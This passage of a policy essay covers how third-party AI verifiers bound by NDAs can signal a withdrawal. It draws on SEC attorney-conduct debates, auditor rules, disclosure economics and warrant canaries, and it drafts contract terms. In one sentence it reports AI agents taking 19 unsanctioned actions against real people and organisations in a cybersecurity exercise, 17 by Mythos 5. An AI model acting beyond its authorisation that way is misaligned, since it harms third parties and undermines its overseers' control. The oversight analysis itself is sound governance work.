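| What about past violations? | The lawyer may withdraw, notify and disaffirm | No duty | The lawyer may disclose to rectify harm, if the company used the lawyer's services |

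Under the alternative, if the company failed to file, the lawyer could tell the SEC about the withdrawal but did not have to. The SEC also asked whether a company should be allowed to stay silent if a committee of independent directors, advised by a lawyer not involved in the matter, found that the departing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since corrected the problem.

Public Citizen thought the alternative much worse than the original because it relied on disclosure by a client that had already refused to fix the problem. It also had no equivalent of disaffirmation, so investors would not learn which documents to distrust. On the other side, the Association of the Bar of the City of New York's *Comment to File No. S7-45-02* (2003) called having the client report the withdrawal instead of the lawyer "merely formalistic", because a client would fear its lawyer's departure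 just as much no matter who had to announce it.

The SEC has adopted neither version. Both were still pending when Moser and Keller (2004) reviewed them in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307*. Moser chaired the ABA's task force on Section 307, and Keller was a liaison to it. The rule the SEC did adopt is still in place, and a copy of its *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* checked for updates in December 2025 lists the same seven sections.

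The ABA changed its own rules in August 2003. Model Rule 1.6 now allows a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury, if the client has used the lawyer's services to further it. After the crime or fraud has happened, the lawyer may also reveal information to prevent, limit or repair the injury. Under the revised Rule 1.13, a company's lawyer must normally report a serious violation to higher authority within the company, and may disclose it outside the company if the board fails to deal with a clear violation of law that is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury. By 2014 most states let lawyers disclose information to prevent a crime or fraud, according to BNA's *Attorneys Caught in the Ethical Crosshairs* (2014).

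These changes made noisy withdrawal less necessary. The ABA had accepted it in 1983 as a substitute for disclosures that the rules then prohibited, and a lawyer who is allowed to tell the SEC about a fraud has less reason to hint at it by withdrawing. Verifiers are closer to the position of lawyers in 1983 than to that of lawyers today, because they have had no similar change and most of the laws that could override their NDAs do not cover an honest disagreement about safety.

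### Would clients stop confiding?

Lawyers objected most strongly that clients would tell them less. The ABA warned that the proposal risked destroying clients' trust, and that some companies would avoid consulting qualified lawyers on close questions about what to disclose. The New York City Bar thought clients would come to see their lawyers as potential adversaries. It was especially worried about internal investigations, in which employees talk to the company's lawyers partly because they expect the conversation to stay inside the company. Moser and Keller added that lawyers might avoid asking hard questions, because an unwelcome answer could force them to resign.

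Public Citizen replied that clients already ran this risk, since the ABA's rules and those of most states allowed a lawyer to disaffirm documents. Texas and Virginia let lawyers reveal more, it argued, and there was no sign that clients there had stopped confiding in them. It also argued that the worst offenders were probably hiding things from their lawyers anyway. Other clients needed lawyers for complicated filings, and the lawyers could not do that work without the facts.

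This reply is good but incomplete. Public Citizen also argued that lawyers seldom used their permission to disaffirm and that a duty would change their behaviour. If so, clients would have had more to fear from the new rule than from the old permission, so the experience of Texas and Virginia is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to it.

The City Bar distinguished lawyers from people whose work the public relies on. It wrote that investors are meant to rely on an audit, so they should hear when the auditor resigns, whereas a lawyer is the company's advocate. A verifier is closer to an auditor by this distinction, because the developer hires it to inform outsiders and has no reason to expect an advocate's loyalty from it.

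But the loss of candour does not depend only on loyalty, because a developer can withhold information from anyone. A developer also needs a verifier less than a listed company needs a securities lawyer. No American statute requires a developer to obtain an attestation before it releases a model, and the White House accord is voluntary. A developer that disliked a noisy-withdrawal clause could hire a verifier that did not ask for one. Public Citizen's best reply, that clients cannot do without their lawyers, is therefore weaker for AI.

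A verifier, unlike a lawyer, has some protection against a developer that withholds evidence, because it can disclaim an opinion and the developer may then not get the clean attestation it wants. This works only if the verifier notices that evidence is missing. It may well not notice if it has little access and relies mostly on what the developer tells it, as Brundage and colleagues found even the best existing audits did in January 2026. The objection should weaken as verifiers get direct access to models and records and depend less on what staff volunteer.

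The City Bar's point about employees applies best to AI evaluation. An engineer at a developer may speak freely to a verifier and then regret it if the conversation leads to a public dispute. Noisy withdrawal exposes the engineer less than a detailed dissent would, because the verifier does not publish what it heard, though the developer could still guess who had talked.

### False alarms

A lawyer who withdraws may be wrong. The ABA pointed out that more time with managers or outside experts might show that there was no violation, and that a premature withdrawal could unfairly harm the company and its shareholders. In a letter that Moser and Keller summarise, Thomas Morgan, a law professor at George Washington University, argued that a lawyer who reports to the company's own officers does not breach the attorney-client privilege, but that reporting to outsiders could injure the company and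 its shareholders.

The threat of withdrawal alone might also do damage. Moser and Keller imagine independent directors who know that their company expects to lose a major customer. They decide not to disclose this yet, because they may keep or replace the customer and an early announcement could cause irreparable harm. If their lawyer disagrees and a rule requires withdrawal, the directors may announce the loss just to keep the lawyer from leaving. The lawyer would then, in effect, have made a business decision that belonged to the board.

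The SEC expected few withdrawals of any kind. For its paperwork estimate, it assumed about ten disclosures a year from some 18,200 companies, because it thought companies would resolve most problems internally. The estimate was an assumption, and in the same release the SEC asked commenters how often companies ignored their lawyers' warnings.

The final rule contains another safeguard, which would have reduced the number of withdrawals if the SEC had gone on to require them. A company also gives an appropriate response if, with its directors' consent, it has another lawyer review the evidence and that lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable" defence, roughly one a lawyer could put forward in good conscience. The City Bar wanted to go further and suspend any duty to withdraw during the review.

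A second reviewer would be useful in AI too, but this standard would be far too low. A company accused of breaking the law is entitled to a defence, even a fairly weak one, but a developer is not entitled to an attestation. Someone could make a respectable argument for a model's safety even if the evidence did not support it, so the reviewer would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough for the claim.

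The danger of a false alarm is otherwise at least as great for a verifier as for a lawyer. Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, and competent teams disagree about how to interpret the results. Ernst & Young's resignation as Super Micro's auditor showed how readily investors take an auditor's statement that it cannot rely on management to mean that the accounts are false.

The City Bar wanted to keep the first notice private. It disliked both proposals but preferred the original on this point, because the company could explain itself to the SEC before investors heard anything. A public filing within two business days would encourage people to "sell now, ask questions later". Two days was also far too short for an independent lawyer to find out who was right. The City Bar noted that the SEC had begun investigating Tyco in July 2000 and did not name Tyco's executives in a civil fraud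 complaint until September 2002.

Private notice would suit an AI verifier if some authority was ready to receive it. But AI verifiers usually cannot wait years for a full investigation, and if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the model. So a verifier would have to give notice that it no longer stands behind a claim well before anyone could establish whether the claim was false.

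The harm from a mistaken withdrawal also depends on how much work the departing party has to give up. The City Bar read the alternative proposal as requiring a law firm to drop all its work for the client, including an unrelated patent case, but Simon thought it covered only matters related to the violation. The difference would matter to an evaluator like METR, which has several projects with Anthropic. If a dispute over one claim ended all of them, METR would no longer see the company's other risks, and that prospect would give it a strong reason not to withdraw.

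### A warning without the reason

Some critics thought that noisy withdrawal would give investors too little information. One commenter, whom the SEC quoted in January 2003, wrote that it "does little to warn investors about what is going on at the issuer". The City Bar feared that over-cautious lawyers would withdraw over trivial matters so often that investors ignored the notices. The ABA, by contrast, expected a notice to trigger a prompt enforcement investigation and perhaps private lawsuits.

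These predictions can both be right, because they concern different readers. Lawyers also use the stock phrase "professional considerations" when a client has not paid, so an investor who read it in isolation would learn almost nothing. But SEC staff would have known that the rule allowed a lawyer to send this notice only after reporting a violation inside the company and getting no adequate response. The disaffirmation would then have shown them which document to examine first, and they had the power to demand the rest.

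Even SEC staff could not have told from the notice alone which cases were urgent, because a lawyer who withdrew over a past violation would have used the same phrase as one who withdrew over a continuing fraud. The proposal also did not specify how much a disaffirmation had to contain, and the SEC asked commenters whether it should.

The objection is stronger in AI, because no public rule defines when a verifier may use a phrase like "professional considerations" and no authority has a duty to follow it up. If a verifier announced today that it had left a developer for that reason, readers could not tell whether the dispute was over a biology test or a fee. Disaffirmation would be more informative, because a verifier that withdrew its support for a named claim about a named model would show readers which claim was in question, even if it could not describe the problem.

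### State ethics rules and the SEC's authority

Much of the legal argument concerned who may regulate lawyers. The ABA warned that notifying the SEC might breach a lawyer's duties to the client under state rules, because the notice was likely to set off an investigation and lawsuits. A lawyer who obeyed the SEC could face discipline from the state or a lawsuit from the client. The notice might also waive the client's privilege, so that opponents in other cases could demand to see the client's communications with the lawyer. The SEC said in its proposal that a notice would not breach the privilege, but the ABA doubted that the SEC could bind the courts on this.

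Public Citizen answered that most state rules already allowed what the SEC wanted to require. New York's code, for example, let a lawyer withdraw an opinion on which a third party still relied, and reveal confidences to the extent "implicit" in the withdrawal. Simon described the effect as a bright yellow flag for anyone relying on the document. Public Citizen also argued that federal rules would override any conflicting state rules, as they had for practitioners before the federal patent office.

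Public Citizen was right about disaffirmation but understated how much the proposal changed when a lawyer had to withdraw. Moser and Keller note that no state required withdrawal merely because the company's response was inadequate and financial injury was likely. State rules generally required greater certainty and a link between the wrongdoing and the lawyer's own services.

After the SEC adopted its milder rule, which permits disclosure but does not require it, the Washington State Bar Association warned lawyers not to reveal information that the state's rules protected. The SEC's general counsel replied publicly that the federal rule prevailed.

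The City Bar also denied that Congress had given the SEC the power to require noisy withdrawal. It found nothing in the Act about reporting outside the company, and argued that a federal agency can override state law only within the authority Congress delegates to it. Public Citizen disagreed, arguing that internal reporting was only the minimum because Section 307 calls for "rules" and "standards" in the plural, "including" one on internal reporting. Public Citizen's reading fits the text better, but no court had to decide the question because the SEC never adopted the rule.

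Most of this does not apply to AI verifiers. Unless they are acting as lawyers, no state bar governs them, and their duty of confidentiality comes mainly from a contract. The developer and the verifier can write an exception into that contract without anyone else's permission. A developer could recreate some of the problem by hiring the verifier through its lawyers and claiming that the findings are privileged, as companies often do when they investigate data breaches. A verifier that wants the right to withdraw noisily should be wary of such an arrangement.

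A government would need a statute only if it wanted to impose noisy withdrawal on developers that had not agreed to it. The dispute over Section 307 is a good reason to make the authority explicit in that statute. The City Bar also objected that a prosecuting agency should not regulate the lawyers who defend people against it, but that objection would not apply here because a verifier does not defend the developer.

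### Does the threat make internal reporting work?

Public Citizen's main argument for noisy withdrawal was that most of its benefit would come from the threat, without any lawyer having to withdraw. A company that knew its lawyer might have to notify the SEC would take the lawyer's internal report more seriously. Without that threat, internal reporting would be weakest where investors needed it most, in companies whose senior officers were involved in the wrongdoing and whose boards were passive or under those officers' influence.

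The lawyers' associations thought up-the-ladder reporting should have a chance to work first. Sarbanes-Oxley and new stock exchange rules were making boards more independent, and the City Bar argued that directors who ignored a lawyer's report would face serious personal consequences. That was a reasonable case for waiting in 2003. But the City Bar asked for the delay so that the SEC could see how the new rules worked, and after more than two decades the SEC still hasn't settled the question.

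Enron partly supports both sides. Moser and Keller cite the law professors Jill Fisch and Kenneth Rosen, who argued that Enron's directors already knew the risks of many of the transactions they approved. If so, another internal report might have achieved little, and an outside threat might have achieved more. But Fisch and Rosen also noted that nobody had shown that Enron's lawyers knew of fraud by its executives, and even a strict rule would give lawyers no reason to withdraw over a fraud they didn't know about.

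This argument carries over to AI most directly. The White House accord gives an external auditor no agreed way to respond if the developer's board committee ignores its findings. A right to leave publicly and disaffirm would give the auditor leverage before it had to leave.

Public Citizen insisted that this had to be a duty, not just a right. Texas already allowed lawyers to disclose a client's fraud, yet Enron's lawyers apparently never did so. The group argued that lawyers who are given the choice rarely act against a client who pays them. The same is probably true of verifiers that depend on a developer for fees or access. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected how readily it contested redactions, and a noisy exit would strain those relations far more. A verifier with a duty to withdraw could at least tell the developer that it had no choice, and other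 developers would have less reason to see it as unusually hostile.

A duty to withdraw also has a drawback. In a 1981 disciplinary case, the SEC itself wrote that premature resignation usually served neither the lawyer's relationship with the client nor the enforcement of securities law, because a lawyer who stayed could keep pressing the client to comply. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show the same advantage in staying. A strict duty would also need a clear trigger, which is harder to define for a verifier than for a lawyer. A lawyer can compare the company's conduct with a statute, but a verifier often has only its own judgement that the tests were too weak.

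The logic of the ABA's 1992 opinion suggests a narrower duty. A verifier would have to disaffirm an attestation it no longer believed if the developer kept using it. Nobody would have to prove that the developer broke the law, because the duty depends on whether the verifier still believes what it signed. This would not help a verifier that had never signed anything. For that verifier, a right to announce its departure may be the most that a developer will accept.

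A right or duty of noisy withdrawal would be of little use if the developer could cancel it. Public Citizen noticed that the SEC's text might let a company prevent a mandatory noisy withdrawal by dismissing the lawyer first, and asked the SEC to extend the duty to disaffirm to discharged lawyers. It also asked for protection from lawsuits for lawyers acting in good faith. A verifier would need both protections, because a developer that expects a noisy withdrawal can end the contract first, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford to defend itself even in a case it would win.

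## What outsiders can infer from a departure or a missing attestation

Critics of the SEC's proposal disagreed about how much an investor could learn from an unexplained withdrawal. The answer depends mainly on how often people withdraw for ordinary reasons.

### A worked example with assumed figures

Nobody has published figures on how often AI verifiers leave or why, so the figures here are assumed. Suppose that 10 of 100 engagements contain a serious dispute. Verifiers leave 6 of those 10, and 9 of the other 90 for reasons such as staffing. A reader who knows these rates and hears only that a verifier has left can put the chance of a serious dispute at 40 per cent (6 of 15 departures), up from 10 per cent before the news.

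A harmless explanation is still more likely than a dispute, and in a dispute the verifier may be wrong about the model. If verifiers were right in half of their disputes, an unexplained departure would mean a one in five chance that the verifier had left because of a claim that was false.

Now suppose that every departure notice must state whether there was a disagreement, as the American rule for auditors requires, and that 5 of the 6 notices that should report one do so. If nobody invents a disagreement, each of those five notices confirms a dispute. The remaining ten departures are one concealed dispute and nine ordinary exits, so a departure without a stated disagreement means a dispute 1 time in 10, the same probability the reader started with. That is still higher than the rate among verifiers that stayed, where 4 of 85, or about 5 per cent, are in a dispute.

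These results change a good deal with the number of ordinary departures:

| Ordinary departures, out of 90 | Chance of a dispute after a bare departure | Chance of a dispute after a departure with no stated disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 25% |
| 9 | 40% | 10% |
| 18 | 25% | 5% |
| 45 | 12% | 2% |

An unexplained departure is alarming if ordinary departures are rare, and readers should then be wary even of a notice that reports no disagreement. When ordinary departures are common, readers need a statement explaining the departure because the departure alone means little. AI testing is probably closer to the second case, since many engagements are short projects. Apollo's team at OpenAI, for instance, has a four-month term. If readers count the planned end of a contract as a departure, nearly every verifier departs and readers learn nothing from it. An early departure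 would be more informative, but readers can recognise one only if they know when the contract was due to end. A developer could also change verifiers every few months so that no single change stood out.

Outsiders can infer more from an unexplained departure if verifiers who leave for ordinary reasons say why. If 8 of the 9 verifiers who left for ordinary reasons published a reason that outsiders could trust, 7 departures would remain unexplained, and 6 of those would be disputes. But a developer in a dispute would also want to give a harmless reason, so this works only if the verifier has to confirm the reason.

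METR let developers leave its 2026 pilot silently, and readers don't learn about a departure of that kind. Suppose the 15 departures are all silent, the other 85 verifiers publish an opinion of some kind, and developers release another 400 models without hiring a verifier. A reader then sees 415 models without an opinion, of which only 6, or 1.4 per cent, had a disputed engagement. If the reader knew which 15 of the 415 had once had a verifier, the figure for those 15 would again be 40 per cent.

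### Why silence ought to be bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argue that people should be much more suspicious of silence. Both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers, but does not have to. They conclude that the seller will end up disclosing the quality unless it is the worst possible. Economists call this the unravelling argument.

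In one example, five developers each have a verifier that has graded the evidence for a safety claim. The grades are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best. Each developer may publish its grade or withhold it, but cannot fake one.

1. Readers first assume that a silent developer is average, a 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 look better if they publish, so they do.
2. Only the 1, the 2 and the 3 are now silent, and their average is 2. The developer with a 3 publishes.
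3. The average of the silent developers falls to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well.
4. Only the developer with a 1 is left. Readers can infer its grade from its silence, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

No law requires anyone to disclose here. But the argument assumes readers know that each developer has a grade and is free to publish it. If an NDA keeps the engagement secret, readers don't know that the developer has a grade.

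Ronald Dye examined this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), where investors are unsure whether a manager has any information to disclose. Suppose five more developers never hired a verifier, and their evidence would have earned a 3 on average. The developers with a 4 and a 5 publish as before. The eight that are still silent average about 2.6, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. That leaves the 1, the 2 and the five without a verifier, and the average is still about 2.6. The unravelling stops there, because outsiders can't tell the developers with a 1 and a 2 from those that never hired a verifier, and both do better by staying silent.

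Readers can infer even less from the verifier's own silence, because a strict NDA keeps it silent whether the grade is 1 or 5. Outsiders can treat silence as bad news only if they know that a verifier was hired and that it could have spoken. The disclosure duty in California's SB 53 helps them learn whether a verifier was hired, and a public register of engagements would help more, but neither would give the verifier permission to speak.

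### Whether people read silence that way

Even when both conditions hold, people may not draw the conclusion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Everybody knew the rules, so a receiver who saw nothing knew that the sender was hiding a number.

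Senders showed high numbers and held back low ones. Receivers who saw no number would have guessed 1 if the argument held fully, but on average they guessed too high. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, so keeping quiet about a low number was sensible. Receivers became more sceptical when the experimenters repeatedly told them what the hidden numbers had been. Readers of AI safety reports seldom get that kind of feedback, because they rarely find out why a verifier's name is missing.

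In a second experiment by the same three economists, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. A complicated report was a string of numbers that the receiver had to add up. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. A rule that forces developers to disclose a departure could therefore achieve little if it lets them bury the disclosure in a long technical document.

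Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from film studios, which sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, usually because it is poor. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films released in the United States between 2000 and 2009 and estimated that withholding a film raised its takings by 10 to 30 per cent. Audiences apparently did not take the missing reviews as a bad sign, although their absence was easy to notice.

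These studies suggest that a developer loses less from a missing attestation than the theory predicts. But the receivers in the laboratory knew that the sender had a number and was free to show it. Readers who don't know this can also be too suspicious.

### The missing British test of Claude Mythos 5.1

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release when developers volunteer them. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that, according to the newspaper, no major model had previously been kept from the institute in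 this way, and that comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has two sections on AISI's tests, one on hacking ability and one on alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has neither, and AISI appears there as a partner in building a benchmark. A careful reader could have noticed the omission on the first day, but only by comparing the document, which runs to more than 200 pages, with an earlier one.

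Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest thing to an explanation, a passage in Anthropic's launch announcement. According to that passage, the model was "only available to a set of US organisations", and Anthropic was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. The passage does not identify who decided which organisations would have the model.

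Anthropic may have feared what the AI Security Institute (AISI) would find. Weeks earlier, AISI had embarrassed the company by cataloguing 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real people and organisations in a cybersecurity exercise that testers ran 122 times. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. However, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the episode, and METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also lacked Mythos 5.1, though it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

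Security is another possible reason. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI had run that exercise with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. The September system card states that external evaluations must now run with Anthropic's blocking filters on. Anthropic and AISI may have needed time to agree on new terms, though neither has confirmed this.

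The third reading, that Anthropic was following the US government's wishes, became the most likely on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" in an interview quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, but did not prove that the request was Anthropic's reason. Anthropic declined to comment.

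Two facts fit this reading less well. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week, and it had earlier tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. The White House may have finished its own review of those models first, or it may have made its request only in September. The published reports do not show which.

The missing AISI test is weak evidence about Anthropic's model, but better evidence of how easily a voluntary tester can lose access. On 9 September, someone applying the unravelling argument would have concluded that Anthropic had something to hide, because AISI normally tests these models and Anthropic could have submitted this one. Some headlines implied the same. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had "declined" to submit the model, which suggests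 a free choice. Two weeks later, it looked doubtful that Anthropic had had a free choice, because a government had asked for the model to be held back.

AISI could have removed some of the confusion, but the Cabinet Office first replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI's director later acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

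The White House withdrew its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. If Anthropic kept another model from AISI while the request stayed withdrawn, the first two readings would become more likely.

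### Statements that a verifier lets lapse

Readers had reason to expect AISI sections in Anthropic's system cards, so they could infer something when one was missing. The sections worked a little like a signal, though nobody had designed them as one. A verifier could create the same kind of expectation deliberately by publishing a statement at regular intervals and not renewing it once it stopped being true.

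Internet companies have for years used warrant canaries to signal by omission. American authorities can demand a user's data and forbid the company to mention the demand. A company that has received no such order may say so, and some do so regularly. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement. Reddit included a canary in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one. Its chief executive told users he had been advised not to say anything either way.

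A verifier's version might read: "As of 1 December, we stand behind every attestation we have published, and no developer has restricted our work in a way we have been unable to disclose." This would restore the condition that an NDA removes, because readers would know that the verifier existed and had been able to speak the month before. It would also work like a noisy withdrawal, since the verifier would not have to say what had changed.

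Readers can badly misread a lapsed warrant canary. When the email provider Riseup failed to renew its canary in late 2016, users speculated about broad surveillance of activists. Riseup explained in February 2017 that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one about an extortion ring and the other about an account used for ransomware. The canary was so broad that two fairly ordinary criminal investigations were enough to prevent Riseup from renewing it. Riseup then adopted a narrower one.

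Statements can also lapse by accident. Suppose 100 verifiers renew their statements every month and forget one renewal in a hundred. They will miss about 12 renewals a year. If 10 serious disputes a year also lead to a lapse, only 10 of the 22 lapses will result from a dispute. A verifier can correct an honest mistake within days, so readers should wait briefly and ask before drawing conclusions.

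A verifier with several clients also has to choose how specific to make its statements. If METR let a general statement lapse, readers could not tell whether the trouble was at Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, and all four might suffer. A separate statement for each developer would avoid this but reveal METR's clients, which could conflict with its confidentiality policy.

A contract can forbid the verifier to publish such statements, and it can probably also treat a lapse as a breach. Many NDAs prohibit indirect disclosure, and a developer could argue that stopping a monthly statement in order to warn people is indirect disclosure. American courts have not settled whether a lapsed warrant canary violates a government gag order, so the history of warrant canaries gives a verifier little protection. Since 2015, Australia has made it an offence to disclose either the existence or the non-existence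 of a certain kind of warrant for journalists' data, and a contract could borrow that wording.

A developer would find it much harder to make the verifier keep publishing a statement that had become false. Defenders of warrant canaries rely on the constitutional rule that the US government generally cannot compel people to lie. That rule does not restrain a private company enforcing a contract, but courts usually refuse to enforce agreements to deceive third parties, and a false assurance that investors relied on could expose both sides to a fraud claim. The verifier could therefore probably stop publishing the statement, but it might still have to pay damages for what stopping implied.

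The verifier can reduce this risk by publishing the statement before it has any clients and by having each new contract expressly allow the statement to lapse. If a developer instead insists that the statement end at signing, readers will see it disappear before testing begins, and the verifier will have no statement left to drop if a dispute arises later.

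## Choosing and drafting an exit signal for frontier AI testing

A verifier that wants the option to leave publicly has to settle the terms before it signs the contract, because a developer has little reason to agree to them once a dispute has begun. December 2026 is a fairly good time to negotiate, because the six companies in the White House accord have until the end of the month to hire an external auditor, and each needs a reputable one to accept the job.

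### Comparing the signals

The table compares the signals available to a verifier under an NDA. The ratings are rough judgements, and a well-drafted contract could improve most of them.

| Signal | What outsiders learn | Confidential matter that leaks | Who can block it | Cost to the verifier | Speed | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exit | Nothing | None | Nobody | Low | Never reaches the public | None |
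| Modified opinion | Which claim has a problem, and what kind | Some, if it gives reasons | The developer, by refusing approval | Moderate, as the client may not return | When the work ends | Low |
| Published dissent | The most detail | The most | The developer, by refusing approval, redacting or ending access | Moderate to high | Days to months | Low, as readers can weigh the reasons |
| Resignation with a filed reason | That the verifier left, and whether they disagreed | Little | The developer, unless somebody enforces the filing | High, as it loses the work | Up to 4 business days, or 14 for the verifier's letter | Moderate |
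| Noisy withdrawal | That the verifier left, and which documents to distrust | Almost none | The developer, if the NDA hides the engagement | High, with a risk of being sued | About a day | High |
| Lapsed statement | That something changed | Almost none | The developer, through the contract | Moderate, with a risk of being sued | Up to a month | High |
| Report to an authority | Nothing, unless the authority acts | Potentially everything, but only to the authority | The developer, unless a law overrides the NDA | Moderate to high | Hours to the authority, perhaps never to the public | Low, as the authority can check first |

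A verifier that can still publish a modified opinion or a dissent, and still trusts the developer's answers, should normally do so.

A verifier that has to leave would probably do best to combine a short public notice, giving a reason from a fixed list, with a full confidential report to an authority. Readers can easily misinterpret the notice by itself, and a report by itself may go unread while the developer keeps citing the verifier's involvement. With both, the public knows to stop relying on the verifier, and the authority can use the evidence to find out whether the model is dangerous.

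### Terms to agree before testing starts

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an evaluator's contract cover four areas: access, security and the handling of information, independence, and legal protection. An exit signal needs six more specific terms, all of which must stay in force after the contract ends, whoever ends it.

First, the developer and the verifier should announce the engagement when it begins. Listed American companies already announce new auditors on Form 8-K. The announcement should give the names of both parties, the subject of the claims (biological risk, for instance) and the date the contract is due to end, so that readers can recognise an early departure. The developer may object that this would tell rivals about a coming model. It could avoid this by hiring the verifier for a year to cover whatever it releases in that time.

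The contract also needs a fixed list of reasons for ending the engagement. Both the "reportable events" for American auditors and Britain's short list of harmless reasons are precedents. A list for AI testing could read:

1. The work is finished or the contract has run its full term.
2. The parties could not agree on price, staffing or another commercial matter.
3. The verifier is no longer independent of the developer.
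4. The verifier did not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion.
5. The verifier disagrees with a claim that the developer has made or intends to make.
6. The verifier can no longer rely on information from the developer.

The verifier should have to give every reason that applies. Otherwise it could cite only its fee and leave out a dispute, as auditors can under the British rule. The list should apply to dismissals too, with a line stating who ended the engagement.

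A developer will dislike the sixth reason most, because it comes close to calling the company dishonest. The contract can let the developer publish a reply beside the notice. The list also helps the developer when a verifier leaves for an ordinary reason, because people may suspect a dispute if no reason is given. This argument is weaker for a developer that expects a real dispute, but that developer will find it awkward to say so when refusing the list.

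The third term is a short statement that the developer cannot edit. The precedent is the short statement that Item 304 allows a departing auditor. The developer's best objection is that even a short text might reveal a secret by accident. To deal with this, the parties can agree on the wording before testing starts, leaving blanks only for dates, the subject and the reason. The developer then has nothing left to review when the verifier leaves. A statement under the fourth reason might read:

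> On 9 March we ended our engagement to assess Developer A's claims about biological risk, which was due to run until 30 April. We did not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion, so we neither support nor dispute those claims. Nobody should cite our involvement as support for them. We have given our full reasons to the recipient named in our contract.

The first sentence adds only the departure date to what the parties announced at the start. The statement does not identify the model, the missing evidence or the person who withheld it. The words "neither support nor dispute" are meant to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that followed Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro. A verifier that had already attested to one of the claims would need another sentence, such as "We no longer stand behind our attestation of 2 February."

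The contract should also name a recipient for the confidential reasons, as Section 10A does for auditors. The verifier is then carrying out the contract when it reports, so it does not need a whistleblower law to excuse a breach. The developer will worry that its secrets could leak from a government office or come out through a freedom-of-information request. American law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from such requests. The verifier can also withhold test questions and dangerous model answers unless the recipient needs them.

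If the developer will not accept any public authority, the verifier could deposit its reasons with an escrow agent, who would release them to an authority on request. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists escrow among the possible precautions for an evaluator's notes, along with company-managed devices and bans on offsite copies. Under the last two, an embedded evaluator could lose all its notes within an hour of resigning. Escrow would preserve the evidence, but an authority would have to know that the evidence existed and ask for it.

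Any replacement verifier should be able to question the one that left. Under American auditing standards, an incoming auditor must ask the client to let the previous auditor answer questions fully, including questions about management's integrity. If the client refuses, the incoming auditor must consider what that implies before taking the job. OPM Leasing's first law firm did not warn the firm that replaced it.

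This should not spread the developer's secrets much further, because the new verifier will have signed its own NDA and will usually have access to the same material. If the developer worries that the new verifier will be prejudiced against it, it can give its side of the dispute at the same meeting. It can't reasonably expect a replacement to start without knowing about the dispute, and if it insists on this, it may be hoping the replacement will miss the problem.

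The last term protects the verifier from lawsuits. The law shields an auditor's Section 10A report from private suits, and Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. A contract can provide part of this protection if the developer promises not to sue the verifier or its staff over the agreed statement or the report to the named recipient. Because a developer may fear having no remedy against a reckless evaluator, the promise can exclude deliberate falsehoods and disclosures to anyone else. The promise would not bind shareholders who lost money when the notice appeared, so a small verifier would also need insurance or the developer's agreement to pay its legal costs.

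A verifier that cannot get all six should insist on the statement and the protection from lawsuits. The statement reveals that the engagement existed, and a small organisation may not dare to publish it without legal protection. The fixed list should probably come next, because it makes the statement much easier to interpret.

### A launch on day 14

The deadlines matter as much as the wording. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on business day 14 of the engagement. On business day 5, the developer refuses to supply a version without safeguards, which the verifier wants for its biological risk tests.

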